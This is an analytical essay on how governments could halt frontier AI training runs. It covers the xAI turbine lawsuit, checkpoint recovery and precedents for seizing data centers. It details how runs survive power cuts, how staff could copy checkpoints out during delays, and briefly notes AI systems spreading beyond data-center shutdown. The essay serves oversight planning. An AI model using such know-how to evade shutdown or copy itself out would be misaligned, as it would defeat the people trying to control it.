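In the usual arrangement for training a model across several sites, each site has a complete copy of the model and trains it on different data. After every step, the sites combine their updates so the copies stay the same. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, a complete set of updates is two terabytes. Sending it in ten seconds takes 1.6 terabits per second, far more than an ordinary internet connection or a collection of Starlink terminals could carry.

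If someone cut the fiber between the sites, the training run would stall within seconds, because each site would finish its current step and then wait for updates from the others. But every site would still have a complete copy of the model, so the developer could restart at one of them with fewer chips. A run split evenly between two sites would continue at about half speed. The disruption would be greater if the developer had divided the model itself, with some layers at one site and the rest at another, because neither site could continue until it obtained the missing layers.

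Some training methods need far less communication. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, lets each group of machines work alone for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. The researchers reported about 500 times less communication than in ordinary training. That would reduce the average traffic in the example above from 1.6 terabits per second to about 3 gigabits per second. The sites could then tolerate a long interruption, and the developer could send the updates by many routes.

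Training across several sites makes a run easier to interrupt but harder to stop for good. A government would have to act at each location to keep the run stopped, perhaps through different utilities and under different state laws.

### China's closure of cryptocurrency mines

China has used electricity suppliers to shut down a large amount of computing at short notice. Bitcoin miners run specialized machines that compete to add transactions to the currency's public ledger and earn new coins. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, China had 46% of the world's bitcoin mining power in April 2021. On May 21, a national government committee announced a crackdown on mining.

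Provincial governments carried out China's crackdown on bitcoin mining, partly through power companies. On June 18, officials in Sichuan, where miners used cheap hydroelectricity, told power companies to stop supplying 26 suspected mining projects by June 20. The computing power of the whole bitcoin network dropped by about half between mid-May and early July, and the Cambridge figures show China's share of that power falling to zero in July.

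After falling to zero in July, China's reported share of mining reached 22% in September 2021. The Cambridge researchers suspected that many miners had never stopped and had used foreign internet connections to hide their location, so the July figure was probably too low. Some miners told CNBC that year that they had spread their machines over several places and bought electricity from small dams outside the main grid. Four years later, the industry tracker Hashrate Index still put China's share at about 14%.

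Other miners shipped their machines abroad. The American share of global mining rose from about 17% in April 2021 to 35% in August. China had removed a great deal of mining computing from its own territory, but the worldwide total had recovered by the end of the year.

A large training run would be harder to hide and to move than a mining operation, because its chips have to work together, while each mining machine can work independently in a shed with a cheap power supply. A developer that lost its site could not spread the same run across a hundred sites at small dams, at least with current methods. It could ship the chips to another large data center, as the miners shipped their machines to Texas, but only if it found one with hundreds of megawatts to spare.

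The American government would have more difficulty than China's in cutting off electricity. Sichuan's officials could give state-owned power companies two days to cut off cryptocurrency miners, without first identifying a shortage on the grid or preparing for a lawsuit from the miners. Most of the mines also bought their electricity. China's campaign worked least well against miners who had found their own supply, and Colossus 2 has 69 turbines to generate its own electricity.

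## Air permits as a means of closure: the Southaven turbine case

xAI powers Colossus 2 partly with temporary gas turbines that it installed without air permits. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI, now part of SpaceX, to shut those turbines down until the company gets permits and fits pollution controls. The NAACP objects to the exhaust and has not asked anyone to stop training a model. But xAI has said its data centers cannot run without the turbines, so the case tests whether a court can shut down an AI site that generates its own power.

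The Southaven case has not led to a closure so far. On May 6 the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that Judge Debra Brown had not ruled on the request by October 24. Earthjustice, one of the two groups representing the NAACP, listed no injunction as of late November on its case page, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. A higher court therefore had no injunction to stay, and nobody has reported that the case interrupted any computing at Colossus 2.

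### When a turbine needs a permit

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for common pollutants and each state writes a plan for meeting them. Once the EPA approves the plan, federal courts can enforce it. Mississippi's plan requires a construction permit for any new "stationary source" of these pollutants. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons of one pollutant a year is a "major" source here and also needs a stricter permit, with emission limits based on the best available control technology. For gas turbines, that technology is usually a catalyst that can remove more than 90% of the nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, from the exhaust.

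NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) puts the potential emissions of the first 27 turbines at about 1,733 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or 64 tons each. At that rate, four turbines would have been enough to make the plant a major source. The next-largest industrial source in the Memphis area emitted 743 tons in the latest reporting year.

xAI relied on an exemption for mobile sources. It emailed the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality on July 25, 2025, and had its answer four days later. Whitlock (2025), in *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines*, accepted on the department's behalf that the turbines needed no permit on two conditions. Each had to stay on a portable unit such as a flatbed trailer, and xAI had to intend to keep each one there for less than 12 months. Whitlock also implored the company to keep pollution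 down because of the county's existing air quality.

The argument for exempting the turbines is that they sit on trailers, and Mississippi's rules exempt mobile sources without defining them. The department has also said that federal requirements for mobile turbines do not apply to temporary sources, according to DeSoto County News. xAI maintained that the units were "operating in compliance with all applicable laws" (Power 107's *NAACP sues xAI over air pollution near Memphis data center*).

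The NAACP replies that EPA regulations do define a mobile source, as a motor vehicle, a nonroad vehicle or a nonroad engine. A turbine is not a vehicle, and gas turbines of this size cannot be nonroad engines because they are subject to the EPA's standards for new stationary equipment. One model at Southaven is almost 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds. xAI set the turbines on concrete pads and connected them to gas, water and power lines. Mississippi's plan also provides a permit for facilities that stay at a site only temporarily, which would make little sense if temporary facilities needed no permit.

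The NAACP seems to have the better argument, and the EPA strengthened it in January 2026. The agency's new rule on turbine emissions describes gas turbines as stationary even when they are mounted on a vehicle to make them portable. Wittenberg (2026) reported in *EPA pokes Musk over using unpermitted turbines for AI* that the rule could complicate Musk's plans for rapid expansion.

### Turbines in Mississippi, computers in Tennessee

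The turbines are in Southaven, about a mile from the computers in Memphis. Mississippi's environmental department can refuse the power plant a permit or take action against it, but has no authority over the data center across the state line.

Shelby County, which includes Memphis, issues air permits on the Tennessee side but has no jurisdiction over the Southaven plant, even though its residents breathe some of the exhaust. The county could petition the EPA under the Clean Air Act's provision on pollution that crosses state lines. EPA administrator Lee Zeldin, who has taken xAI's side in the lawsuit, would decide the petition.

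The EPA can enforce the act in both states. A federal court can also enforce it at a citizen's request, and its order would bind xAI wherever the company operates. The NAACP's claims concern only the turbines, however, so Judge Brown could order xAI to turn them off but would have no basis in this case for ordering it to stop a computation.

### From 18 turbines to 69

xAI kept adding turbines while the dispute went on.

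| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 29, 2025 | Mississippi's regulator exempts the turbines from permits |
| August 2025 | xAI installs the first 18 |
| December 2025 | The total reaches 27 |
| February 13, 2026 | The NAACP gives the 60 days' notice required before suing |
| March 11 | Mississippi permits a separate, permanent set of turbines |
| April 14 | The NAACP sues; aerial photographs show 33 temporary turbines |
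| May 6 | The NAACP asks for a preliminary injunction |
| June 15 | The Justice Department asks to join the case and dismiss it |
| July | Mississippi regulators count 69 temporary turbines |
| July 30 | Mississippi sets dates for retiring them |
| September 18 | The federal government appeals to the Fifth Circuit |
| October 19 | Judge Brown lets the government join but refuses to dismiss the case |
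| October 23 | The Justice Department files a claim against the NAACP |
| October 30 | Judge Brown refuses xAI's own request to dismiss the case |

The July 30 order came as the first turbines were reaching their 12-month limit. It let 13 turbines run past the limit, three of them by up to five months, according to News From The States' *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (Lin, 2026) attributes the extension to a delay in the permanent turbines. Whitlock had made the exemption depend on the 12-month limit, so the state could have told xAI to apply for permits or switch those turbines off, but it chose to relax the condition until replacements were ready.

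In a similar, earlier case in Tennessee, xAI powered Colossus 1 with unpermitted turbines. After residents of the Boxtown neighborhood objected, Shelby County eventually issued a permit for 15 turbines that required catalytic controls. Colossus 1 kept running with cleaner exhaust.

### The attempt to dismiss the case

Under federal procedure, a plaintiff may drop its own case without the judge's permission if the defendant has not yet filed an answer, and xAI had not. The Justice Department relied on this rule in its June motion, *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026). It argued that the United States could join as a plaintiff and then use the rule to end the whole case, including the NAACP's claims.

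The department pointed out that Congress made the EPA and the states the main enforcers of the Clean Air Act and meant citizen suits to supplement their work. In *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), which concerned a similar water pollution law, the Supreme Court had warned against letting citizens pursue penalties that the government had chosen to forgo. The federal government had considered the Southaven case and decided that any penalty or shutdown would be against the public interest, and Mississippi agreed. The department argued that the government had carried out its enforcement responsibility by making this decision, so the NAACP could not claim to be filling a gap in enforcement.

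The department also made a constitutional argument. Article II gives executive power to the President, and the penalties in this case would go almost entirely to the Treasury. It argued that a private group seeking such penalties acts as a public prosecutor with no public official in charge. The False Claims Act lets private people sue over fraud against the government and lets the government dismiss their suits. The department wanted the court to read a similar dismissal power into the Clean Air Act. But Congress wrote that power into the False Claims Act expressly, so its absence from the Clean Air Act could equally mean that Congress did not want it there.

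The Justice Department's first filing seems to have contained a mistake. Under the Clean Air Act, the right to join a citizen suit belongs to the EPA's administrator, but the EPA told reporters it was not a party to the dispute (ABC News, *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center*). By July 8 the department had added the administrator, Lee Zeldin, to the motion (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026, *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*).

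xAI filed its own motion to dismiss in June. It argued that the NAACP could not sue on its members' behalf and that states have "primary responsibility" for carrying out federal air standards, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). It also argued that such suits were unconstitutional and that it had relied on the state's letter. The last point has some force, because xAI asked the responsible regulator before installing the turbines and got a written answer in its favor.

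### Judge Brown's rulings

Judge Brown told the parties in August that she intended to deny the government's request to dismiss the case, but she did not issue a written ruling then. On September 1 the government asked her to rule by September 10 or pause the case (Moltzen (2026), in *Trump Admin Backs Musk in Data Center Fight against NAACP*). On September 18 it appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, treating the lack of a ruling as a denial. The Fifth Circuit refused to pause the case, and Judge Brown later called the appeal premature, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

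In her October 19 order, she let the administrator join the case but found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the act that allowed the government to end it on its own (quoted in Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026)). She reasoned that Congress let the government block a citizen suit only by bringing its own case and pursuing it diligently. The EPA has brought no case against xAI.

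The judge also held that the national-security argument was irrelevant to the motion. The Justice Department had taken a similar position, arguing that courts should not review its reasons for dropping a case. As a result, no court has decided whether the military's need for Grok outweighs the neighbors' interest in cleaner air.

The department's October 23 claim asks Judge Brown to declare that the NAACP's case cannot go ahead over the government's objection. She had rejected that argument four days earlier, but a formal ruling on the claim would presumably give the department something to appeal to the Fifth Circuit, where it might do better. In a 2024 case against ExxonMobil, eight of that court's judges worried that citizen suits could usurp the executive's role in enforcing the law. Seven disagreed, partly because the federal government had supported that suit, but it opposes the NAACP's.

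On October 30 Judge Brown rejected xAI's motion as well. She held that the NAACP could sue and that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan. She found no violation of Article II because citizen plaintiffs seek to redress harm to themselves and "are not exercising the federal government's executive power" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). In her view, the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its position, but this position did not bind the court (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026).

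Judge Brown has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, but the company has few defenses left without the mobile-source exemption. xAI's reliance on the state's letter could still reduce any penalty, because the act requires courts to consider a company's good-faith efforts to comply.

The rulings also matter to other developers that install turbines with a friendly regulator's approval. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* predicted that a win for the plaintiffs would confirm that private enforcement can continue even after a state agency has given its approval.

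### How long the permit route takes

No court ordered any turbine turned off in the more than nine months between the NAACP's notice in February and late November. The federal government caused some of the delay. In May it told Judge Brown that it might join the case, and she set the filing deadlines with that in mind. She scheduled a hearing on the injunction for August 24 and later proposed October. Even the August date was more than six months after the notice, and many training runs would finish in that time.

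Fines would not have stopped the turbines sooner. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If a judge counted each of the 69 turbines as a separate violation, the total would be about $8.6 million a day. Gaffney cites an estimate that AI data centers earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, Colossus 2's 946 megawatts of computing equipment would bring in roughly $26 million to $31 million a day, so SpaceX could pay the maximum fine and keep most of that revenue.

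The federal government could use the same law much faster than the NAACP can. The EPA does not have to give 60 days' notice before suing, and it can order a company that lacks a permit to stop building a major source. If pollution poses an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health, the agency can seek an immediate shutdown. An administration that wanted to halt a training run at Colossus 2 could therefore base its legal case on the missing permits. SpaceX would call this a pretext, but courts seldom excuse a violation because officials had another reason for pursuing it.

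The shutdown would last only until the power plant complied, after which xAI could run any computation. The permanent turbines that Mississippi permitted in March should emit almost 425 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, less than a quarter of what the first 27 temporary ones could emit. The NAACP has appealed that permit too. If the permit survives and the Tennessee Valley Authority's new connection is working, an order against the temporary turbines would remove little of the site's power. The same order in mid-2026, when Colossus 2 had no utility supply, could have shut down the whole site once its batteries ran out.

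### The Pentagon's interest in Grok

On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models. Three days later the Justice Department went to court to keep xAI's turbines running.

A sworn declaration from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, supported the motion. Stanley called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". He described Grok as one of four proprietary models advanced enough for national-security work, and one of three suitable for critical operations on Secret and Top Secret networks. According to Stanley, Grok helped American forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. He warned that limits on xAI's energy or spare computing power would severely affect many tools that Pentagon staff use.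 xAI later told the Fifth Circuit that the military relied on Grok for targeting.

The government's strongest argument is that the military has few alternatives. Only three models are suitable, so losing one would make the Pentagon depend more heavily on the other two suppliers. Stanley also stressed that Grok has to keep improving, so it needs machines for training as well as for running the current version.

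Grok may not need all of Colossus 2, since SpaceX rents a large share of the site to other developers. If a court ordered half the turbines shut off, SpaceX could give Grok priority on the remaining power, though it would lose rent and might owe its tenants compensation. The passages of the declaration that the department quotes in its motion do not establish that the military's version of Grok runs at Colossus 2. Models on classified networks usually run on separate machines, so a power cut in Memphis might delay the next version without affecting the current one.

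Laura Thoms of Earthjustice dismissed the national-security argument as an attempt to protect wealthy technology companies from pollution law. The government also had other reasons to intervene. Its motion cites President Trump's policies on energy and American dominance in AI, and its theory about citizen suits would apply equally to a factory with no military customers. It might well have taken xAI's side without the Pentagon contract, which is worth up to $200 million, or about five days of Anthropic's payments to SpaceX. The Pentagon's need for Grok was therefore only part of the reason for the intervention, but it was the government's most urgent argument.

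That argument could still decide whether xAI has to turn off the turbines. Before granting an injunction, a judge must consider the plaintiff's likelihood of winning, whether it faces irreparable harm, the hardship to each side, and the public interest. The October 30 ruling strengthened the NAACP's case that it is likely to win. As evidence of irreparable harm, its brief describes a member with a heart condition who lives less than a mile from the plant and worries about breathing the exhaust in her garden. A couple about 5.5 miles away have limited their time outdoors. On hardship and the public interest, the government can cite *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar because the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the possible harm to whales.

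SpaceX could also use the declaration against a later administration. If officials ordered the company to stop training a new version of Grok, its lawyers could cite the Pentagon's own sworn statement that national security depends on continuing to improve Grok.

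## Seizing a site and keeping a training run stopped

If a court had ordered the Southaven turbines off in mid-2026, SpaceX could have resumed its training run as soon as it found other power. A developer locked out by its landlord or suspended by its cloud provider could also resume, because it still has its checkpoints and needs only enough chips to load them onto. To keep a run stopped, a government has to control the chips or the checkpoints for as long as the halt lasts.

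### Why runs survive interruptions

Developers expect interruptions in large runs and design the runs to recover. Meta's Llama 3 run was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs but still spent more than 90% of that time on useful training, according to Meta's own report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, later detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs, or more than 400 a day, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). It still spent 97% of the time on useful training.

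Larger clusters fail more often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Meta cluster with 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. In ordinary training, one broken GPU stops all the others, and restarting them takes up to ten minutes, which can leave only eight minutes in every 18 for training.

Meta's engineers divided a training cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its group drops out and the others keep training. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay after a failure from ten minutes to three and raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%.

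This design makes a partial shutdown much less effective. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs spans several buildings, and Meta keeps each group inside a single building. If officials cut the power to one of five buildings, the run would probably lose about a fifth of its groups and continue more slowly. They would have to cut off every building to stop it.

Some runs also restart automatically. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes one command that stops a run cleanly and another that relaunches it from the latest valid checkpoint. A separate program monitors training for signs of trouble and can return the run to an earlier checkpoint and relaunch it. If officials cut the power without disabling such software, the run might resume soon after the power came back.

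### What a sudden power cut destroys

A power cut destroys the work done since the last checkpoint. Salpekar and colleagues save one to remote storage every 100 training steps, and a step takes about 20 seconds:

100 × 20 seconds = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes

A cut at a random moment would on average destroy half of that, 1,000 seconds of work. On 100,000 GPUs this comes to about 28,000 GPU-hours. If the chips are H100s running at 40% of full speed, the loss in operations is:

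100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 1,000 = 4 × 10²²

A run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order, would lose 0.04% of its work. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX works out to about $5.30 per GPU-hour. At that price, the lost computation would be worth about $150,000.

The table repeats the calculation for developers that save less often.

| Time between checkpoints | Average loss | GPU-hours lost | Share of a 10²⁶-operation run | Value at $5.30 per GPU-hour |
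|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 minutes | 17 minutes | 28,000 | 0.04% | $150,000 |
| 3 hours | 1.5 hours | 150,000 | 0.2% | $800,000 |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 600,000 | 0.9% | $3.2 million |

Even in the last row, the developer loses less than 1% of the run. The idle time afterwards costs far more than the lost work, since 100,000 GPUs at that price are worth about $13 million a day.

A government that could only interrupt the run would have to keep doing so. If the run saved a checkpoint every 33 minutes and took ten minutes to restart, the government would need to cut the power again within 43 minutes of its return to prevent any new progress from being saved. The developer could respond by saving more often.

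### Checkpoints and copies

A checkpoint for resuming training is several times larger than the model. *TierCheck* (2026), a paper on saving checkpoints efficiently, gives the usual size as 14 bytes per parameter. The model's weights take two of those bytes, and the other 12 hold a more precise copy of the weights and the running averages that the training software uses to adjust them.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. At those rates, a model of that size has:

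- 5.6 terabytes of weights at two bytes per parameter;
- 39 terabytes in a full checkpoint at 14 bytes per parameter.

The largest data center drives hold more than 100 terabytes, so an employee could carry the full checkpoint out of the building on one. Developers often compress finished models further, and Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte.

Ordinary training also produces many copies of the model. In Meta's design, each of the 10 to 20 groups holds the whole model in memory, and the checkpoints are in remote storage, which may be in another building.

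Some developers keep their checkpoints closer to the chips. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes further training of a smaller model, in which the developer saves the 923-gigabyte full checkpoint on the training server's own drive. Replacing that server loses the checkpoint, so seizing the server would take the checkpoint too. But the developer also saves the roughly 225 gigabytes of weights separately, and could probably resume from those with some loss of progress.

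Officials could order the developer to delete every copy of the weights, but they could not confirm that it had. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He points out that even tamper-proof logs would not prove deletion, because a developer might extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the chips.

Early in a training run, the government can keep it stopped more easily by controlling the chips than by hunting for checkpoint files, because a half-trained model still needs a huge cluster to finish training. Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Near the end of a run, the latest checkpoint is almost a finished model, and the developer might complete it on a much smaller cluster. A stop order is therefore much less useful if the government waits that long.

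Seizing the chips at one site may not be enough to keep a run stopped either. If officials sealed Colossus 2, SpaceX could try to move its run to Colossus 1, because its agreement with Anthropic lets it take capacity back for its own projects, or it could rent machines elsewhere. Unlike a police guard at one gate, a court order against the company can cover all of its sites.

Cloud providers can then help a government keep the training run stopped, even though none of them runs the original site. Few companies could rent tens of thousands of GPUs to SpaceX at short notice, and a government could order each of them to refuse.

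### Three seizures

Governments have closed computing sites before, though the sites were much smaller than an AI campus.

#### MineOne

In May 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne to sell its cryptocurrency mine in Cheyenne, Wyoming. Chinese nationals ultimately owned the company, and the mine was within a mile of an air force base that houses nuclear missiles. Biden acted under section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which lets a president block or reverse foreign acquisitions that threaten national security. Morrison Foerster's *President Biden Orders Cryptocurrency Miner to Divest Property Near Missile Base* describes this as the first presidential order to block a real estate transaction.

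The order *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads* (Federal Register, 2024) gave MineOne 90 days to remove its equipment and 120 days to sell the property. It immediately banned the company from "physical or logical access" to the site and the machines, except as needed to carry out the order. "Logical access" presumably means logging in remotely. MineOne had to certify its compliance every week. Officials could inspect its computers, copy its records, interview its staff and object to a buyer.

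MineOne had agreed to sell the mine five days before the order. On September 17, about four months after the order, the American mining company CleanSpark (2024) announced that it had closed on its second site in Wyoming. *Former Chinese Crypto Mine Near Cheyenne Air Force Base* (Jean, 2024) reports that the federal committee that reviews foreign investment approved the purchase. MineOne cleared the building itself, so police did not have to seize it.

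The order achieved Biden's goal of changing the site's owner, but he wasn't trying to reduce computing. CleanSpark planned to install its own mining machines there, and MineOne could use its old ones elsewhere once the sale was complete. A stop order for an AI site could copy the access ban and the weekly certificates, but it should require the developer to leave the chips in place instead of removing them.

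Section 721 itself would not help against SpaceX's own run, because it applies only to foreign acquirers.

#### CyberBunker

German police raided a data center known as the CyberBunker in September 2019. Its operators hosted illegal drug markets and other criminal sites on servers in a former NATO bunker in the town of Traben-Trarbach. More than 600 officers took part, including the elite federal unit GSG 9, and they seized about 200 servers, according to the German broadcaster DW.

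The bunker went five floors underground and had iron doors, a fence and surveillance cameras. Johannes Kunz, the regional police chief, considered it a huge success that his officers got in at all (ITPro's *"Bulletproof" dark web data centre seized by German police*). They also had to break through the site's digital security.

None of the suspects was in the bunker at the time. Data Center Dynamics reports that police arrested seven people at a local restaurant and near Frankfurt, and carried out separate raids abroad. Arresting the managers away from their computers would have made it harder for them to erase the servers, and the same approach would make sense for an AI site.

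The raid followed a five-year investigation, according to Slashdot's *The Cold War Bunker That Became Home To a Dark-Web Empire*, which summarizes a *New Yorker* article. Prosecutors expected going through the data to take months or years.

This raid closed the site, but Krebs on Security (2019) reports that police had already shut down another bunker-based hosting company involving at least two of the accused. The 2019 arrests probably did more than the seizure of the servers to prevent a third. In 2021 a court in Trier convicted eight people.

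#### Dallas

In March and April 2009 the FBI used search warrants to seize servers from hosting companies in Dallas while investigating a suspected fraud against telecommunications companies, including AT&T and Verizon. The owner of one of the hosting companies said that agents had taken about 220 servers, along with routers, cabinets and power strips.

Many of the machines held the data of customers who were not suspects. The owner of Core IP Networks, another of the companies, said the raid had cut off about 50 businesses. One of those businesses, Liquid Motors, supplied software to car dealers and immediately sued to get its servers back. A federal judge refused to order their return because the FBI had good reason to think they contained evidence. The FBI was willing to copy the company's data for it, however. The owner of Core IP later received a 40-year prison sentence for his part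 in the fraud.

A raid on Colossus 2 could do similar harm on a much larger scale, because other developers rent machines there. The Dallas ruling suggests that a court might not act quickly to protect those developers.

| | MineOne, 2024 | CyberBunker, 2019 | Dallas, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Presidential order under section 721 | German criminal investigation | Federal search warrants |
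| Time | About four months to clear and sell | Five-year investigation before the raid | Two raids about three weeks apart |
| People | The company's own workers, with federal inspections | More than 600 police | Teams of FBI agents |
| What happened to the machines | The company removed them | Police seized about 200 servers | The FBI took hundreds of servers |
| Result | A new owner planned to resume mining | The site closed, and eight people were convicted | A fraud conviction, and outages for other customers |

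### What differs at a gigawatt campus

The police in Germany and Texas were able to carry the servers away, but that would be impractical at a large AI site. Oracle planned about 400,000 chips for Stargate Abilene. At 72 chips to a rack, they would fill around 5,600 racks. Each rack weighs nearly 1.4 metric tons, for a total of more than 7,500 tons. Moving them would take about 400 truckloads, and technicians would first have to disconnect the cables and drain the coolant from every rack.

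A government would have to seal the site instead. Its officers could lock the breakers open to keep the power off and guard the electrical rooms. They could also remove the servers that store the checkpoints and those that run the scheduler. These occupy a small part of the site, so seizing them would be closer in scale to the CyberBunker raid. The developer could replace them within weeks, so the site would still need guards.

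#### Cooling

Liquid cooling makes an inexpert shutdown risky. Each of these racks produces about as much heat as 80 household space heaters, and pumps push coolant through metal plates on the chips to remove it. If someone stopped the pumps while the chips were working, the chips would overheat within a minute or so. Sensors should turn the chips off before they are damaged, but officials would not want to rely on that with billions of dollars of equipment at risk. The safer order is to stop the computing first, then cut the power to the racks, and leave the pumps running until everything is cool.

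If a site stays closed for months, stagnant coolant can corrode metal parts or grow bacteria that block the narrow channels over the chips, and outdoor pipes may freeze in a cold winter. A closed site therefore still needs some electricity and a few technicians. If the government let the machines deteriorate, it would also find it harder to argue that it owed the owners nothing.

#### Sudden changes in power

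Stopping a large job abruptly also disturbs the power supply. Meta found that when all the GPUs training Llama 3 started or stopped together, the data center's power use could change instantly by tens of megawatts. SpaceX's own work at Colossus 2 uses hundreds of megawatts. If that load stopped suddenly, the gas turbines might shut down and cut power to the tenants' machines, although the batteries should absorb some of the change. Ending the job in stages would avoid the sudden drop.

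#### Guards and staff

An American AI company's security guards are unlikely to fight federal marshals with a warrant. But they could spend half an hour checking papers at the gate, which would give an engineer inside enough time to send the model's checkpoints elsewhere. Officials would therefore want to control the network lines and the people with passwords before arriving at the site.

The people who know how to run the site work for the developer, and the government would need many of them. CleanSpark expected to hire about 40 people for two Wyoming bitcoin mines with a combined 75 MW. At the same ratio, Colossus 2 would need about 600, and an AI cluster is more complicated than a bitcoin mine. The government could try to borrow engineers from Nvidia or a cloud company, but those engineers would need time to learn the site's layout.

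Keeping the existing staff and changing who gives them instructions would be more practical. When President Truman took over the steel mills in 1952, his Secretary of Commerce told the companies' presidents to keep running them for the government. A court could similarly appoint a receiver, an independent manager who takes charge of a company's property, and order the employees to follow the receiver's instructions. At Stargate Abilene, Oracle already has its own staff who could carry out a shutdown. At SpaceX's site, the receiver would depend on people whose employer opposed the order, and some might work slowly or quit.

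### Orderly and forced stops

In an orderly stop, the developer's staff save a checkpoint, end the job and turn off the machines in the right order. Saving the full checkpoint takes about 70 seconds in the *FlashNext-RL* system and might take several minutes on a larger cluster. A careful shutdown of the whole site could take a day.

An orderly stop also destroys very little work, because the staff save a checkpoint just before they end the job. Saving that work is a minor benefit to the government, which gains more from having people who can unlock encrypted drives and show inspectors which job was running, where the checkpoints are and who has copies. Other customers' machines also stay on.

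A forced stop makes sense when the staff refuse to cooperate or when the government cannot safely give them notice. A developer warned an hour in advance can use the time to copy its model. If a model is already attacking other computers, even a few minutes' delay may do more harm than a rough shutdown. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down dangerous AI systems confined to data centers, but they doubt whether it is technically feasible once a system has spread widely to personal computers.

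Officials could combine the two methods. They could first disconnect the outside network lines, then give the staff a short deadline to save a checkpoint and end the job, with electricians standing by at the breakers. During that time, officials would need to watch SpaceX's satellite links and any portable drives. If the staff missed the deadline, the electricians would cut the power to the racks and leave the cooling on.

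An orderly stop leaves the developer with a checkpoint from which it can resume training without losing progress. The government could reduce this risk by having the staff encrypt the final checkpoint and give the only key to a court. The developer would get its work back if it won its case, and investigators could examine the model with the judge's permission. But encrypting the final checkpoint wouldn't lock earlier ones stored elsewhere, and resuming from one of those might set the developer back only half an hour.
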